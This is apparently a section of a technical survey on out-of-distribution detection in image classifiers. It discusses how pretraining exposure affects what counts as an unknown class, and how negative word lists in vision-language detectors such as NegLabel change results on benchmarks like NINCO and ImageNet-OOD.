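Models differ in how much their training exposes them to a class outside their label set. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K includes correctly labelled photographs of fur seals. CLIP and similar models learn from web images with captions, some of which presumably mention fur seals. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from large image collections without labels, so their training may include images of fur seals but not the name. Of the eight classifiers that Rozumnyi and colleagues compared, only the ResNet-50 had no training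 images from outside ImageNet-1k.

### Is a fur seal unknown?

The permissive and non-permissive criteria compare an image with the names of the known classes. Neither takes the rest of the training data into account, so a fur seal is OOD under both.

There are good reasons to define unknown classes by the label set alone. The classifier can't output "fur seal", so any label it gives the image is wrong, and a user needs the detector to flag the image whatever data the network was trained on. If pretraining changed an image's status, two classifiers with the same label set but different pretraining would need different test sets. Hardly anything would count as unknown for a model trained on billions of web images, and outsiders could rarely check, because developers often keep such data private.

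The case for the opposite answer is that a test may be meant to predict how a detector will handle an object that nobody anticipated. A good result on fur seals could then be misleading, because the network has already been trained to tell them from sea lions. Krumpl and colleagues make this objection to ImageNet-OOD. Its photographs come from ImageNet-21K, so pretrained networks may have been trained on similar images, which would inflate their results. They raise the same concern about the usual datasets of birds, cars and aircraft, which are so small that researchers often start from a network pretrained on ImageNet.

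It seems best to keep the fur seal in the OOD set, since the classifier still has to reject it, and to record which test classes the pretraining covered. Readers could then compare the results for those classes with the results for the rest.

### Does pretraining help more with familiar classes?

Bitterwolf and colleagues made this comparison for NINCO. Of its 64 classes, 55 fall under a class in ImageNet-21K and nine do not. If exposure to a class were what mattered, pretraining on ImageNet-21K should lower FPR@95 much more for the 55 than for the other nine. The table gives the mean FPR@95 without and then with pretraining.

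| Network and score | 9 classes outside ImageNet-21K | 55 classes inside it |
|---|---|---|
| ViT, MSP | 70.0% → 56.5% | 69.4% → 51.1% |
| ViT, relative Mahalanobis | 56.2% → 36.9% | 57.2% → 30.2% |
| ConvNeXt, MSP | 74.1% → 61.4% | 63.2% → 44.9% |
| ConvNeXt, relative Mahalanobis | 56.8% → 37.4% | 61.2% → 43.2% |
| SwinV2, MSP | 72.4% → 66.3% | 69.5% → 48.6% |
| SwinV2, relative Mahalanobis | 56.9% → 42.7% | 60.6% → 55.7% |

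Bitterwolf and colleagues saw no substantial difference between the groups. But with MSP, the familiar classes gained 18 to 21 points across the three networks, compared with 6 to 14 for the others. With relative Mahalanobis, the familiar classes gained more on the ViT, about the same on the ConvNeXt and less on the SwinV2. Nine classes are too few for a firm conclusion, and Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that the groups also differ in difficulty. Still, pretraining clearly helps with classes it didn't cover, so much of the benefit must come from better features in general.

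Exposure also does not guarantee detection, since the pretrained ViT's Mahalanobis detector still accepted nearly all the fur seals. Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested an EfficientNet trained with the addition of JFT-300M, a very large image collection. With its best detection score, the model had a mean FPR@95 of about 56% on NINCO, slightly worse than the 54% for the same architecture without the extra images.

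Most of NINCO's classes appeared in these networks' training data, but most of its photographs come from other sources. The objection to ImageNet-OOD is stronger, because a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K may have trained on the test photographs themselves. Rozumnyi and colleagues' results allow a rough check. Each figure below takes the result from the best of 21 detectors for each network, then averages those results over the networks in the group.

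| Networks | NINCO | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet-1k only | 59.4% | 64.1% |
| Five networks trained with ImageNet-21K labels | 23.3% | 30.0% |
| DINOv2 and DINOv3, pretrained without labels | 23.7% | 39.6% |

The five networks trained with ImageNet-21K labels do about as well as the DINO networks on NINCO but almost ten points better on ImageNet-OOD, as one would expect if familiarity with the photographs helped. But the ResNet-50, which had no such help, is only five points worse on ImageNet-OOD than on NINCO, while the five networks are seven points worse, which is evidence against that explanation. Familiarity may have inflated some scores, but the networks differ in too many ways for these figures to establish that.

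### Wheat, almonds and cigarette butts

Krumpl and his co-authors address the problem with ICONIC-444, their dataset of images from an industrial sorting machine. It has four classification tasks, whose known classes are 7 almond products, 12 varieties of wheat, 29 kinds of seed and kernel, or 324 foods. Images of other foods are near-OOD, and images of glass, stones and other non-foods are far-OOD. An "extreme" group contains ordinary photographs from ImageNet and other public datasets.

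The dataset is large enough to train a network from scratch. The two main networks in the study, a ResNet-18 and a small transformer, had no pretraining, so the unknown classes were new to the model as well as absent from the label set. Averaged over both networks and all four tasks, MSP had an FPR@95 of 68.8% on near-OOD images, 60.7% on far-OOD images and 57.2% even on ordinary photographs. The best score, GRAM, uses statistics from a network's intermediate layers. It accepted almost none of the ordinary photographs but 35.7% of near-OOD images and 19.8% of far-OOD images. In the almond task with the ResNet-18, GRAM accepted 90.6% of wood pellets and 57.6% of cigarette butts.

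Krumpl and colleagues also tried larger networks pretrained on ImageNet or web images. These had no clear advantage, especially on the near-OOD and far-OOD images, whereas pretraining on ImageNet-21K helps a great deal on NINCO. This difference fits the exposure argument, since few public photographs show a single grain of wheat falling past a blue light. It fits equally well with the simpler explanation that features learned from ordinary photographs are of little use for grains of wheat.

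ICONIC-444 therefore cleanly tests unfamiliar classes in one narrow setting, but it can't show how much exposure inflates results on ImageNet. The dataset is also now public, and the test will stay clean only as long as developers keep the images out of their pretraining data.

### Classifiers whose label set is a list of words

Changing the label set of an ordinary classifier means training a new final layer, but a vision-language model such as CLIP needs only a new list of class names. Its image encoder turns a picture into a vector h, and its text encoder turns a phrase such as "a photo of a sea lion" into a vector e. The model is trained to place the vectors of matching images and captions close together. To classify a picture, it computes the cosine of the angle between h and the vector for each class name, then picks the name with the highest value.

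Adding "fur seal" to the label set makes fur seals a known class without changing the model. So whether a class is unknown to the label set is a separate question from whether it is unknown to the model.

A class can also be in the label set and still be unfamiliar to the model. *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) calls this "zero-shot shift". CLIP classifies ordinary photographs well but is less accurate on satellite images and close-ups of textures, which were presumably rarer in its training data. With textures as the known classes, CLIP was also very poor at detecting other textures, and a small ResNet-18 trained on texture images did much better. *COOkeD* therefore averages the class probabilities of CLIP, a linear classifier trained on CLIP's image features and an ordinary classifier.

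### Adding words for unknown classes

If a vision-language detector uses only the known names, a fur seal can match "sea lion" far better than the other 999 and so get a high score. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, add a second list of words for things outside the label set. Their score, NegLabel, is the share of an image's total similarity that goes to the known names:

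S(x) = Σ_i exp(cos(h, e_i)/τ) / [Σ_i exp(cos(h, e_i)/τ) + Σ_j exp(cos(h, ẽ_j)/τ)]

The vectors e_i represent the known names, and the vectors ẽ_j represent the negative words. The temperature τ is 0.01, which magnifies small differences. This is needed because CLIP's cosines are typically about 0.3 for a matching image and text and 0.1 for a mismatch.

Suppose the known names are "sea lion" and "bagel", and a photograph of a fur seal has cosines of 0.30 and 0.10 with them. The negative words "treaty" and "stapler" both have a cosine of 0.10:

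S = (e³⁰ + e¹⁰) / (e³⁰ + e¹⁰ + e¹⁰ + e¹⁰) ≈ 1.00

The detector accepts the fur seal. If we add the negative word "fur seal", with a cosine of 0.32, the score falls to about e³⁰ / (e³⁰ + e³²) = 0.12. For a photograph of a sea lion with the two cosines reversed, the score is 0.88. Adding "fur seal" therefore separates the two animals, which "treaty" and "stapler" don't do.

Jiang and colleagues choose their negative words from WordNet's nouns and adjectives, keeping the 10,000 that are furthest from the known names. They measure each word's distance to the name at the 5th percentile, roughly the 50th closest of 1,000, so that one unusual name can't rule a word out. They also divide the words into 100 groups and average the groups' scores, which reduces the effect of a negative word that matches a known image.

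They use a simple probability model to justify having so many words. Each negative word matches a known image with probability p₁ and an unknown image with a higher probability p₂, and the detector counts the matches. Suppose p₁ is 1% and p₂ is 1.5%. With 1,000 words, known images have about 10 matches and unknown ones about 15, and random variation leaves FPR@95 at about 52%. With 10,000 words, the counts are about 100 and 150, and FPR@95 drops below 1%.

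The model requires p₂ to be higher than p₁. But a fur seal looks no more like a treaty or a stapler than a sea lion does, so the two probabilities are about equal, and adding more distant words will not separate the two animals.

Jiang and colleagues found that 10,000 words worked better than 1,000 or 50,000. The 10,000 most distant words gave an average FPR@95 of 25.4%, compared with 34.7% for 10,000 random words. The test images were plants, textures and two sets of scenes, Places and SUN. Many SUN images show known objects, as do many in Places and Textures. *NegRefine* (Ansari, Wang and Xiong, 2025) puts the share in SUN at 26.2%. These sets also contain few close relatives of known classes, so testing on them could hardly show what distant words miss.

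### Negative words as a criterion

Adding "Sumatran orangutan" to the negative words makes the detector more likely to reject that species, as the permissive criterion would allow. Without that phrase, the photograph will probably match "orangutan" best, and the detector will accept it. Whoever chooses the negative words therefore also chooses how to interpret the class, perhaps without noticing.

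NegLabel's default rule leaves out most near siblings because their names resemble the known ones, so the detector tends to accept close relatives of the known classes. This is more lenient than even the non-permissive criterion, under which accepting a fur seal is still a mistake.

The rule occasionally makes the opposite mistake and admits a word for a kind of known object. Ansari and colleagues show this with an ImageNet photograph labelled "daisy". The photograph's cosine was 0.319 with "daisy", but 0.348 and 0.342 with the negative words "blue-eyed african daisy" and "african daisy". With only these three words, the score would be 0.03, and the detector would reject a known flower. The percentile rule may admit such words because a word can be very close to "daisy" and still be far from the 50th closest name. WordNet's tree would not have prevented the mistake either, because it lists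 the African daisy beside the daisy instead of under it.

Ansari and colleagues used a language model to clean a word list from CSP, a later method based on NegLabel. For each word, they asked the model whether it was a subcategory of any of the ten most similar known names. They removed 307 words this way, or 3.6% of the list, including "morchella" (a mushroom), "tandoor" (a stove) and "calendula" (supposedly a daisy). Calendula, the pot marigold, belongs to the daisy family, but many gardeners wouldn't call it a daisy, so the model's answer relied on a broad reading of the word. Removing the words lowered average FPR@95 by 0.9 points, to 30.8%.

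Negative words can also cause a detector to reject an image containing an ID object when another object in it matches a negative word. In another ImageNet photograph, a bee sits on a flower. "Bee" had a cosine of 0.302 and the negative word "tickseed sunflower" 0.319, so the detector rejected the image, although it is ID under the any-object rule. Ansari and colleagues also test the phrase "bee and tickseed sunflower", which had a cosine of 0.344. Because adding the bee improved the match, their method raises the image's score. Together with the cleaned word list, this reduced FPR@95 on NINCO from 68.7% to 62.0%.

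### Eight models with different word lists

Rozumnyi and colleagues measured the effect of the words on Fi-ImageNet-1k, using eight vision-language models and the same known names throughout.

| Negative words | Number of words | Mean FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 77.8% |
| WordNet words furthest from the known names | 5,000 | 74.6% |
| Likely unknown classes suggested by a language model (EOE) | 500 | 70.2% |
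| Siblings of each known class written by a language model | about 19,600 | 58.6% |
| WordNet words and siblings combined | about 24,600 | 58.8% |
| The true names of the unknown classes | 522 | 13.8% |

The figure without negative words is a generous baseline, because it uses the best of seven scores for each model. EOE, an earlier method, adds a penalty to the NegLabel score. The other rows with negative words use the plain NegLabel score, so they differ only in their negative words.

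To get the siblings, the researchers asked GPT-5.4 for 20 close relatives of each known class and deleted any that were themselves known class names. These words worked better than the WordNet list for every model. The number of words doesn't explain the improvement, since adding the 5,000 WordNet words to the siblings changed almost nothing. Asking for more siblings made the results worse, with FPR@95 rising to 60.9% at about 74 per class.

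On other test sets, the best list was different:

| Test set | WordNet words | Siblings | Both | True names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% | 40.4% | 5.2% | – |
| Places | 47.7% | 73.4% | 63.1% | – |
| NINCO | 44.9% | 50.4% | 40.7% | 5.3% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 66.3% | 55.5% | 53.6% | 17.0% |

Distant words work best for plants and scenes, which have little in common with most known classes, and siblings work best for the close relatives in Fi-ImageNet-1k. Over the 13 test sets other than Fi-ImageNet-1k, the combined list had the lowest average, 46.8%, slightly better than the WordNet words at 47.2%. Choosing a list therefore means deciding which kinds of unknown object to detect.

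The result with the true names shows that most images in Fi-ImageNet-1k are unknown to the label set but not to the models. With those names, the models' existing features are enough to separate the images from the known classes. Five of the eight models had an FPR@95 below 10%, and the best, SigLIP2-g, reached 6.0%. The smallest, CLIP-B/16, had an FPR@95 of 33.6%, so a larger share of these classes may be unknown to it.

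The 13.8% is a bound rather than the performance of a usable detector, because the names came from the test set's own labels, and someone who deploys a detector doesn't know which unknown objects will turn up. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues note that supplying the names of the unknown classes can count as an unfair advantage. The list of true names also contains no unnecessary words, whereas a practical list has to cover far more than 522 classes, and every extra word is another chance to match a known image by mistake. The figure therefore estimates the best result that improving the word list could achieve with these models and this score. It isn't a proven minimum, since a different score might do better.

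The bound also depends on the criterion used to produce the labels. The true names include those of the many close relatives of known classes in Fi-ImageNet-1k. If one of these were a Sumatran orangutan, the non-permissive criterion would require removing its name from the list and its photograph from the test set.
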